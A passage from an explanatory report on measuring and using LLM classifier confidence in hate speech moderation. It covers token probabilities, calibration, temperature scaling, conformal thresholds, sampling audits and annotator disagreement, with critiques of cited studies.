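The operator can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers are "hateful", the score is 0.9. A variant called semantic uncertainty groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and the method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model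 that was often very confident about sarcastic comments on which people disagreed. Over five repeats, its answers to the same comment had a standard deviation of only 0.009, so repeating the question would have revealed almost nothing.

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared token probability, stated confidence and agreement on implicit hate speech, which conveys hatred indirectly. It tested three language models on three datasets. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, token probability was the best at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on one set of social media posts, token probability ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 67% for agreement and 63% for stated confidence. Agreement did worse partly because a few repeated answers allow only a few possible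 scores, such as 3/5, 4/5 and 5/5. Increasing the repeats from 3 to 13 helped but did not close the gap.

Those models are now very old. Wawer and Chudziak tested two of the same methods, agreement and stated confidence, along with semantic uncertainty, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano on 1,000 posts. They compared the scores with how much human annotators disagreed, rather than with the model's mistakes. Semantic uncertainty had the highest correlation (0.35), followed by agreement (0.31) and stated confidence (0.26). None of these correlations is strong enough for the scores to reliably identify the posts people disagree about.

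### A second model that predicts mistakes

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these scores in a second, much simpler model trained to predict whether a language model's verdict is right. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a moderation company that serves advertisers, and the language model is prompted to act as a chief marketing officer.

For each kind of harmful content, the language model must answer with one digit:

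- 0: no
- 1: yes
- 2: inconclusive evidence, because context is missing or the material is ambiguous
- 3: inconclusive definition, because the policy does not cover the case or conflicts with itself

A single digit has a single token probability, which makes the uncertainty easy to measure. Suppose the probabilities are 0.20 for "no", 0.70 for "yes", 0.08 for "inconclusive evidence" and 0.02 for "inconclusive definition". The highest is 0.70, which is 0.50 above the next. The entropy is 1.23 bits, equivalent to an even choice between about 2.3 answers (2 to the power of 1.23). Bachar and colleagues calculated such features twice, once over the five most probable tokens of any kind and once over the valid digits alone. They added the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, a confidence band from "very low" to "very high", and two flags that record whether the answer was 2 or 3.

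The second model is a ridge regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights using verdicts already marked right or wrong, and penalizes large weights because many of the features overlap. A further step converts the total into s, the estimated probability that the verdict is right. If s reaches a chosen threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, a person reviews the post.

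The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each pairing of a text with a label counts as a separate case. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with categories for death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. It has no category for hate. The researchers removed some of the correct verdicts from the data because mistakes were otherwise too rare for the second model to learn from. The test data had about 900 text cases, including 150 wrong verdicts, and about 300 video cases, including 45 wrong verdicts.

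The table gives results for five of the seven language models tested on text. "Ranking" is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one. The single scores were the highest token probability, its lead over the second-highest, and entropy.

| Language model | Ranking, best single score | Ranking, second model | Sent to people, cheapest single score | Sent to people, second model |
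|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | 331 | 148 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | 275 | 151 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | 258 | 212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | 315 | 227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84 | 205 |

On text, ranking improved for all seven models, though some gains were tiny. On video, it improved for only three of nine, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 75% to 68%. When the researchers removed one group of features at a time, most models did worst without the token probabilities. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it also helped. The paper does not report results for hate speech separately, so the method may work better or worse there than these averages suggest.

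### What the savings are worth

Bachar and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a cost. Let c_mis be the cost of accepting a wrong verdict and c_rev the cost of a review. Their formula is

C = c_mis × (wrong verdicts accepted) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (wrong verdicts reviewed) + c_rev × (right verdicts reviewed)

Accepting a correct verdict costs nothing. The cost of a review, c_rev, was calculated from reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of an undetected error, c_mis, from the business a company would lose when such errors drove customers away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. With GPT-4o mini on text, accepting every verdict without review would have cost $127. The total was $132 with the best single score, and the second model reduced it to $38.

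The formula exaggerates the saving because it double-counts the benefit of catching an error. A wrong verdict that goes to review already drops out of the first term, but the formula subtracts c_mis for it again in the second term. That term should be c_rev for each wrong verdict reviewed. The published figures imply that around 100 of the 148 verdicts sent to people were wrong. Counting each of those once gives a total of roughly $120, only slightly less than the cost of accepting everything. For the other six language models tested on text, the same correction leaves little or no saving.

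This is because, if a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing is worthwhile only when at least 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong, and even a good error predictor will struggle to achieve that. The second model is still more useful than the single scores, since for most of the language models it sent far fewer correct verdicts to people for review.

Different costs for errors and reviews would give a different answer. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, as a wrongful removal did in the earlier example, review would be worthwhile whenever more than a tenth of the reviewed verdicts were wrong. Harm to a person whose permitted post is removed counts toward c_mis only if it loses the company business. The formula also assigns the same cost to a wrongful removal as to missed hate speech.

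### Why step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence

Bachar and colleagues also tried making the language model write out three steps of reasoning before it answered. They left this version out of their reported results because it raised confidence and made the scores match actual accuracy less well. They give no figures for this effect. The way language models generate text probably explains it.

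A language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it. Once it has written "this post compares migrants to insects, which is dehumanising", it will almost certainly answer 1. The probability of that answer then reflects how well it fits the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In another run on the same post, the model might have written "this post quotes an insult in order to condemn it", and the answer 0 would have been just as likely. The probability of the final digit does not capture this uncertainty about which reasoning the model will produce. Generating several lines of reasoning and comparing the answers could capture it, but each one requires another run.

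*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed the effect with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The model reasoned and answered, then did both again with its earlier text still in the conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 1.

Studies of other tasks have found that reasoning has mixed effects on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about the climate. It overstated their confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models more confident in wrong answers. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini but only 2 for Claude.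 *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on problems with several solutions, longer reasoning lowered models' confidence and made it more accurate. None of these experiments involved moderation, so a platform that wants its model to reason should measure the effect on its own posts.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases of inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers, while cases of inconclusive definition lead to a policy change or retraining. The wedding joke should go to a senior reviewer, because the rule against ethnic insults is clear enough and the reviewer can decide quickly after opening the thread and finding that the speaker is the bride's brother. Even a senior reviewer needs access to the thread to know who wrote the joke.

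A Facebook post saying "I hate women" is a better candidate for the policy team. Its meaning is plain, but it is not entirely clear whether Meta's policy allows it. If such posts go to ordinary reviewers, each has to guess what the company wants. Some will remove the post and others will leave it up, so people who wrote the same thing will be treated differently. The policy team has the authority to decide the question once and write down the answer for everybody.

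Bachar and colleagues describe missing evidence as data uncertainty and an unclear policy as model uncertainty. The second label is doubtful, because training data can't teach a classifier a rule that nobody has made yet. Retraining helps only after the policy team has decided on the rule.

The separation also depends on the language model choosing the right digit. If the model answers "yes" to the wedding joke with high confidence, the joke goes into neither group. The experiments show that the two flags help predict mistakes, but they do not test whether the model can distinguish missing evidence from an unclear policy. Inconclusive answers also made up less than 5% of the data.

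## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

The cost rules treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. That works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Choosing which posts people should review depends instead on ranking, which is how reliably the classifier gives wrong decisions lower confidence than right ones.

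A classifier's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right decisions from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier is right about 75% of posts and gives every decision a confidence of 0.75. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help reviewers choose which posts to check. If it instead gave 0.99 to every right decision and 0.98 to every wrong one, reviewers could find all the mistakes by checking the posts scored 0.98, but the scores would be badly calibrated because every decision scored 0.98 would be wrong.

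### Measuring and repairing calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers divide the decisions into groups by confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Average confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
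|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Confidence is too high in every group, so this classifier is overconfident by nine percentage points on average.

Most language models are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models (language models trained to spot unsafe messages to and from chatbots). Even the best had an average calibration error of 0.144 on users' messages and 0.114 on chatbots' replies.

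Temperature scaling is the standard repair. Engineers take the number z that the classifier produces before the logistic function and divide it by a constant, T, called the temperature. They choose the T that makes the scores fit a set of labelled posts as closely as possible. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5:

| z | Score before | Score with T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
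| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Dividing every z by the same positive number keeps the posts in the same order. It also keeps the sign of each z, so no post crosses 0.5. But scaling does change what happens to posts when the platform uses a fixed review band. With a band from 0.2 to 0.9, the classifier would have removed the first post and left up the third without human review. After scaling, both go to a reviewer.

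### The risk-coverage curve

To measure how well confidence ranks decisions, researchers sort them from most to least confident and imagine automating only the top part of the list. Coverage is the share of decisions automated, and risk is the error rate within that share. In the example above, automating only the most confident group gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 15%. Adding the middle group raises coverage to 80% and risk to 20.6%, and automating everything raises risk to 25.5%.

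Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the classifier's mistakes are mostly among the posts it is least confident about, risk falls steeply as human reviewers take over more of those posts. If confidence is unrelated to mistakes, the curve is flat, and choosing posts for review by confidence works no better than choosing them at random. Temperature scaling doesn't change the curve because it doesn't change how posts are ordered by confidence.

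### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured both properties on the same items, along with which kind of mistake each model made. The items come from seven existing benchmarks, or standard test sets, with about 200 from each, half harmful and half benign. Only ToxiGen is mainly about hate speech. It contains machine-generated statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using a slur, and Hu used those that people had rated clearly toxic or clearly benign. ToxiChat covers the broader category of offensive language in conversations. BeaverTails and Aegis cover many kinds of harm, WildGuard has harmful and deceptive requests to chatbots, XSTest has harmless requests that look dangerous, and Ethics asks whether described actions are immoral.

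Hu tested six general-purpose models that anyone can download. Each had to choose option A (flag) or B (do not flag) and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probabilities of the two options.

| Model | Benign flagged, all | Harmful missed, all | Benign flagged, ToxiGen | Harmful missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 33% | 2% |
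| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 12% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 61% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 94% | 1% |

Llama flagged 85% of benign items, including a ToxiGen statement that coming out to one's parents had been hard and freeing. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". On ToxiGen, each model's errors were skewed even further in the same direction.

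The prompt accounts for some of this. When Hu swapped the letters so that A meant "do not flag", Llama's rate of wrongful flags on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, the swap cut the share of immoral actions OLMo missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its rate of wrongful flags from 3% to 73%. Hu did not repeat the swap on ToxiGen. An operator should try both orders before attributing errors to the model or relying on it.

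The next table gives the results for confidence, using token probabilities.

| Model | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Errors, all decisions | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
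| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama still flagged nearly everything, because scaling cannot move a post's score across 0.5. Before scaling, Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, a difference that its single overall figure did not show.

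Sending the least confident half of the classifications to people, rather than a random half, lowered the error rate on the rest by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had the same calibration error, but the half sent to people would contain 84% of Qwen's mistakes and only 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% in a random half.

Four guard models flagged only 4% to 19% of benign items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. But two of them missed far more harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. All of these models are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Half the items in the test sets are harmful, so the error rates are not estimates for a live platform.

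### Stated confidence or token probability

Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six general-purpose models. In earlier hate speech tests by Zhang and colleagues, token probability had the lower calibration error in five of the nine pairings of model and dataset, and stated confidence had the lower error in the other four. In both studies, token probability did better on ranking in every case.

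Part of the explanation is that each method tends to produce scores in a narrow range, however difficult the posts are. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence often clustered around 0.7 to 0.8, while two of their three models had token probabilities mostly above 0.9. The prompts may have encouraged the clustering in stated confidence, because their worked examples gave confidences between 60% and 90%. On hard datasets, where the models were often wrong, stated confidence happened to be closer to their actual accuracy. On ToxiGen, where LLaMA-2 was right 92% of the time, its stated confidence was too low. Hu's models were right only 54% to 86% of the time and had extreme token probabilities, so less extreme scores were bound to look better.

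*Express Your Doubts* (2025) suggests a reason for the extreme probabilities. A model that is 70% sure of an answer gets the most questions right by giving that answer every time, which means assigning it a token probability of 1. A model trained to answer correctly may therefore have token probabilities near 1 even when its stated confidence is a reasonable 70%.

The text before an answer also affects the probability a model assigns to it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and asked for a confidence. Changing the context reversed which method had better calibration in 8 of 20 tests. However, these tests used factual questions with short written answers. When the models chose a lettered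 option, as they did in Safety-Flag, the effect on calibration was small for four of the five models, so it probably explains less of the conflict in moderation.

A platform that can see token probabilities can resolve the conflict with temperature scaling. Scaled token probabilities had lower calibration errors than unscaled stated confidence for five of Hu's six models, and scaling did not affect their better ranking. The platform has to fit the temperature using the same prompt it will use on live posts, and refit it whenever that prompt changes.

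### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of turning scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores have poor calibration. The platform needs a calibration set of labelled posts that the classifier did not see in training. To get the right label 90% of the time, it would do the following:

1. For each of the n calibration posts, subtract the probability the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A large result means a bad mistake.
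2. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new post, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the platform keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.3. If a post has a 0.8 probability of being hateful, the platform keeps only the label "hateful", because "not hateful" has a probability of 0.2. If the probability of being hateful is 0.6, the platform keeps both labels and sends the post to a person. It does the same for every post with a probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

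The method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. But a post that keeps both labels always counts as a success. If 600 of 1,000 posts keep both labels and go to reviewers, all 100 permitted failures could fall among the 400 automated decisions, making a quarter of those decisions wrong.

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) applied the method to online comments. The classifiers met the 90% target almost exactly, and would have misclassified about 41% of the comments sent to review. On the comments they handled alone, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 72% to 81%. The system can also send a comment to review because it predicts that people would disagree about it, a problem discussed in the next section. The comments were labelled for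 toxicity, so these figures may not carry over to hate speech.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error, including wrongful removals. Suppose a platform wants to remove no more than 1% of permitted posts. It scores 999 permitted posts and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It sets the threshold at the score in position 990 (0.99 × 1,000) and removes only posts that score higher, which include at most nine of the 999. A new permitted post from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of removal.

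*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) used the same calculation on Wikipedia discussion pages, with a cap of 10%. It reports that the resulting system caught 70% of toxic comments.

A 1% cap would allow 9,950 wrongful removals a day in the earlier example of a million posts. To allow no more than about 100, the cap would have to be 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 labelled permitted posts. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one post with an unusually high score could stop the platform from removing almost anything automatically.

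Users may care more about a different figure, the share of removals that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that can cap it, although they tested it only on question answering. For each candidate threshold, the platform counts the mistakes among the labelled posts it would have removed and adds a margin for bad luck. One version of the margin is

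√(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of removals, K is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If 50 of 1,000 removals are wrong and δ is 0.05, the upper limit is 8.9% with one candidate threshold and 10.5% with 20. The same threshold passes a 10% cap in the first case and fails it in the second, because trying many thresholds makes it easier to find one that looks good by chance. The theorem includes this correction for K, but the algorithm printed in the paper leaves it out, so anyone copying the algorithm should put it back.

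A cap on the overall error rate can also leave some posts with far more mistakes than others. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested software that uses videos of operations to confirm when the surgeon has a safe view. With a cap of 10%, the rate of false confirmations was almost exactly 10% overall, but 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. When the researchers added a separate limit for disputed videos, the share of safe views that one system confirmed in time fell from 33% to 11%. A platform that set separate caps for disputed posts would probably see a similar drop in the number of decisions it could automate.

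### When the posts change

These guarantees depend on new posts being so similar to the calibration posts that nobody could tell the two sets apart if they were shuffled together. This assumption fails on social networks in several ways.

A news event may change only the mix of posts. After an attack, many more people write about a religion, but a given sentence may be just as likely to be hateful as before. If the platform can estimate how much more common each kind of post has become, it can give those kinds more weight in the calibration set and restore the guarantee.

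New slang is harder to deal with. If the calibration posts were written before "umbrellas" became code for an ethnic group, reweighting them won't help, because any that contain the word use it in its old sense.

Attackers can also keep rewording a post until it gets through, so the posts that reach the site are the ones the classifier handles worst. Liu and colleagues found something similar with messages designed to get past chatbots' safety rules. The WildGuard model still had an F1 score of 92.8% on these messages, but its calibration error was 0.349.

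If hate speech becomes rarer but permitted posts stay the same, the classifier still removes no more than 1% of permitted posts. But a larger share of its removals are wrong, so a cap on that share can fail. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) handles such changes in medical cases by using three separate samples of recent data: one to estimate the new base rate, one to set the thresholds and one to check the results.

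For gradual change, a platform can give recent posts more weight. The guaranteed success rate then becomes

1 − α − 2 × (weighted average distance)

where α is the permitted error rate and the distance runs from 0, when old and new posts follow the same pattern, to 1, when they have nothing in common. With an α of 0.1, an average distance of only 0.05 reduces the guarantee from 90% to 80%. Nobody knows the true distance, so in practice the platform can't calculate the guarantee it has. It can keep labelling new posts and resetting the threshold, but using only the latest posts means having fewer of them, which makes the threshold less reliable.

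Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, are therefore wrong to say that conformal estimates remain valid when the data change. Their experiment does not depend on that claim. They compared how well the probabilities from 11 models matched the hate speech labels that different groups of annotators chose, and found that some models predicted the labels of minority groups accurately but with low confidence. They did not use the conformal method to set a threshold or cap an error rate.

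### Finding confident mistakes

Dietrich objects that no person will ever see a post the classifier gets confidently wrong. None of these methods solves that problem, and neither does raising the threshold. *SIRF*, a moderation system built for industry, acts without human review only on the cases it is most confident about, which *SIRF* (2026) presents as a protection for legitimate users. But in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hatefulness scores were offensive but not hateful, a result similar to HateDay's. A platform that automatically removed only that top 0.5% would still make many mistakes, and its reviewers wouldn't see them because they would be checking other posts.

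The platform can find such mistakes by having people review a random sample of confident decisions. Suppose the classifier's average confidence in its automatic removals is 0.97. If that confidence is accurate, about 3% of the removals should be wrong. Auditors check 1,000 removals chosen at random, without seeing the scores, and judge 80 to be wrong. Allowing for chance, the true error rate should be between about 6% and 10%, at least double what the classifier's confidence implies.

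That conclusion depends on the auditors' accuracy. If they misjudge 5% of posts, a true error rate of 3.3% would also produce about 80 apparent mistakes, and the classifier's confidence would be nearly right. A second expert should therefore check the 80 disputed removals and some of the 920 that the auditors approved.

Platforms typically calculate precision by having experts audit a random sample of enforcement decisions, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta. The paper warns that this figure comes from inside the system it measures and that companies rarely check it against anything else. Auditing removals also doesn't measure how much hate speech a platform missed, so the platform has to sample the posts it left up as well.

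Sampling the posts that the classifier confidently leaves up takes much more work, because hate speech is rare among them. Suppose 500 of the 980,000 such posts each day are "umbrellas" posts. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 40% chance of including at least one. Over a week of daily samples the chance rises to 97%, but the auditors would have read 7,000 posts to find three or four.

Auditors can find more of the hate speech a classifier misses by sampling some posts at a higher rate. They might read one in ten posts containing a word whose use has suddenly increased, and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 1,000. They still need the second group because some new coded hate speech will use words that are already common.

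## When people disagree, and when errors fall unequally

Auditing a sample of removals works only if the auditors can tell which removals were wrong. Careful readers often disagree about hate speech, but most datasets don't show this because researchers reduce several annotators' answers to one label per post. Of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, researchers took a simple majority for 48, brought in extra annotators for 27, held meetings to settle disputes for 8 and threw out disputed posts for 9. For more than half of the datasets, they did not report who the annotators were.

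In one early project, people labelled tweets that contained words from a list of hateful terms. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by a majority of annotators, and 1.3% by all of them. So at least one annotator disagreed on about three in four of the tweets that the majority called hate speech.

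Simple agreement figures can hide how much people disagree about hate speech, because most posts are obviously not hate speech. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether a post was hate speech. After correcting for agreement expected by chance, the score was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

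### Scoring a classifier against everybody's opinion

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured what this disagreement does to a classifier's test results. They used Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which 4 to 10 people had judged whether each comment was toxic. Some disagreement is only carelessness, so they began by estimating how often people give an answer that is not their usual one. The data made this possible because they included 100,696 repeat annotations, in which someone labelled the same comment again. The method works as follows:

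1. Find out how often people contradict themselves. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time.
2. Convert this into a slip rate, f. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so 0.291 = 2f(1 − f), and f is about 0.176.
3. Remove the slips from the vote. If 6 out of 10 annotators called a comment toxic, the share who really hold that view is about (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or 65%.
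4. Draw ten labels at random from the corrected split and test the classifier against each one. A verdict of "toxic" on this comment will be right for about 65% of the labels and wrong for the rest.

The researchers applied this test to a popular model and to an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer. They reported ROC AUC, the chance that a comment labelled toxic scores higher than one labelled non-toxic, with ties counting as half.

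| | Oracle, majority labels | Oracle, adjusted | Real model, majority labels | Real model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The oracle's precision of 0.77 means that if a platform removed only comments that most people found toxic, 23% of the opinions about those comments would still be "not toxic". Its recall of 0.49 means that about half of all "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority found acceptable. The real model dates from the late 2010s, but a better model would not solve this problem, because the oracle already matches the majority perfectly.

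The figure of 0.73 depends on how the researchers estimated slips. Another method gave 0.81, and assuming no slips gave 0.70. Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is not quite right for ROC AUC. The oracle answers only yes or no, so it treats a comment that splits people 6 to 4 the same as a unanimous one. A classifier that predicted the share of people who find each comment toxic could rank the unanimous comment higher and get a higher ROC AUC. That is a reason to keep graded scores, though the platform still has to decide whether to remove each comment.

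### Who gets a vote

Majority labels also depend on who the annotators are. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. For posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). People who thought hate speech was very harmful tended to give higher ratings (0.53), and those who wanted offensive speech to be unrestricted tended to give lower ones (−0.47).

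Race made less difference. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found harmless posts in African American English. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in that dialect as more racist, especially posts containing a reclaimed slur. So hiring a more racially diverse group of annotators may not be enough to prevent this bias.

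Those participants gave their own reactions, without a definition of hate speech to follow. A platform's reviewers apply a written rule, which may reduce the effect of their beliefs. However, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve agreement.

The direction of political bias also depends on the posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label election posts as hate speech. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently help explain why opinion on a post is polarised. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against predicting an individual's labels from their group.

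Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed making explicit whose judgments count. Their method, jury learning, predicts how different annotators would label a post, and the operator decides which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. A jury for toxic comments might include more women and Black people, who are often targets of harassment. According to Stanford HAI, the juries that moderators chose in a test changed 14% of decisions. The method lets users see who the company chose, though it does not settle who ought to be on the jury.

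### A disputed post and a risky decision

If people disagree about a post, a classifier should ideally be unsure about it. Yadav tested this in October 2026 on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, the collection behind Jigsaw's dataset, and chose most of the sample to include more disputed comments than usual. The model was a cheap commercial product (about $0.000025 per comment) that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav calls it "System One" to conceal its name.

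Yadav asked the model ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, and compared two measures of doubt:

- The model's own confidence came from the main question, whether the comment was toxic. Doubt was highest when the answer had a probability of 0.5.
- The spread over sub-questions came from six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav calculated the entropy of each answer and took the average, so doubt was high when several of the answers were close to 0.5.

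The model's own uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04), while the spread over sub-questions had a correlation of 0.60. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, although only 30% of people had called it toxic.

Yadav then used each measure to choose which comments a person should review, with penalties of 5 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. This time the model's own confidence did better. Its score, which combines the penalties over every possible amount of review (lower is better), was 0.504, compared with 0.542 for the spread and 0.546 for choosing comments at random.

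The costs explain why finding disputed comments did so little good. Here the share of people who call a comment toxic takes the place of p in the earlier cost rule:

| Share calling it toxic | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |

People disagree most about the second comment, but reviewing it has no benefit because removing it automatically is already expected to do so little harm. The first comment is much less disputed, but it is worth reviewing because either automatic decision is expected to do a fair amount of harm.

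Using the model's own confidence to find comments like the first one worked partly by luck. The model was badly overconfident. When it gave a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of people on average called the comment toxic. That happens to be close to 17%, the point at which leaving a comment up and removing it are equally bad choices. When Yadav corrected the probabilities and sent the comments nearest 50% to people, the result was slightly worse than choosing comments at random.

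The result also depends on the costs. Yadav tried 15 combinations of costs, all of which treated a miss as worse than a wrongful removal. The model's own confidence did better in 12 of them, but did worse whenever a miss was only twice as bad as a wrongful removal. With the earlier costs of 10 for a wrongful removal, 5 for a miss and 1 for review, reviewing a comment that splits people evenly would save 1.5. A platform that worries more about wrongful removals than misses would therefore have good reason to review many disputed posts.

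There are several other reasons not to treat the spread over sub-questions as a general solution:

- It did not work on hate speech. On a separate set of 7,599 comments, it was barely better than chance at finding the most disputed ones.
- The questions have to match the reasons people disagree. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted someone did not help.
- It helped only the two general-purpose models. Perspective's own confidence already reflected disagreement quite well, and the spread was worse.
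- The benefit was much smaller on a sample of 435 comments that all the models had scored.

Still, a platform probably needs separate measures to find risky decisions and disputed posts. The earlier cost rule finds risky decisions if the probabilities are well calibrated, and an ordinary reviewer can often resolve these by looking at the context. To find disputed posts, the platform needs a measure that it has checked against actual disagreement among people.

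Reviewers will disagree about disputed posts too, so a panel or the policy team should decide them, not whichever reviewer happens to be free.

### Dialect, identity and reclaimed words

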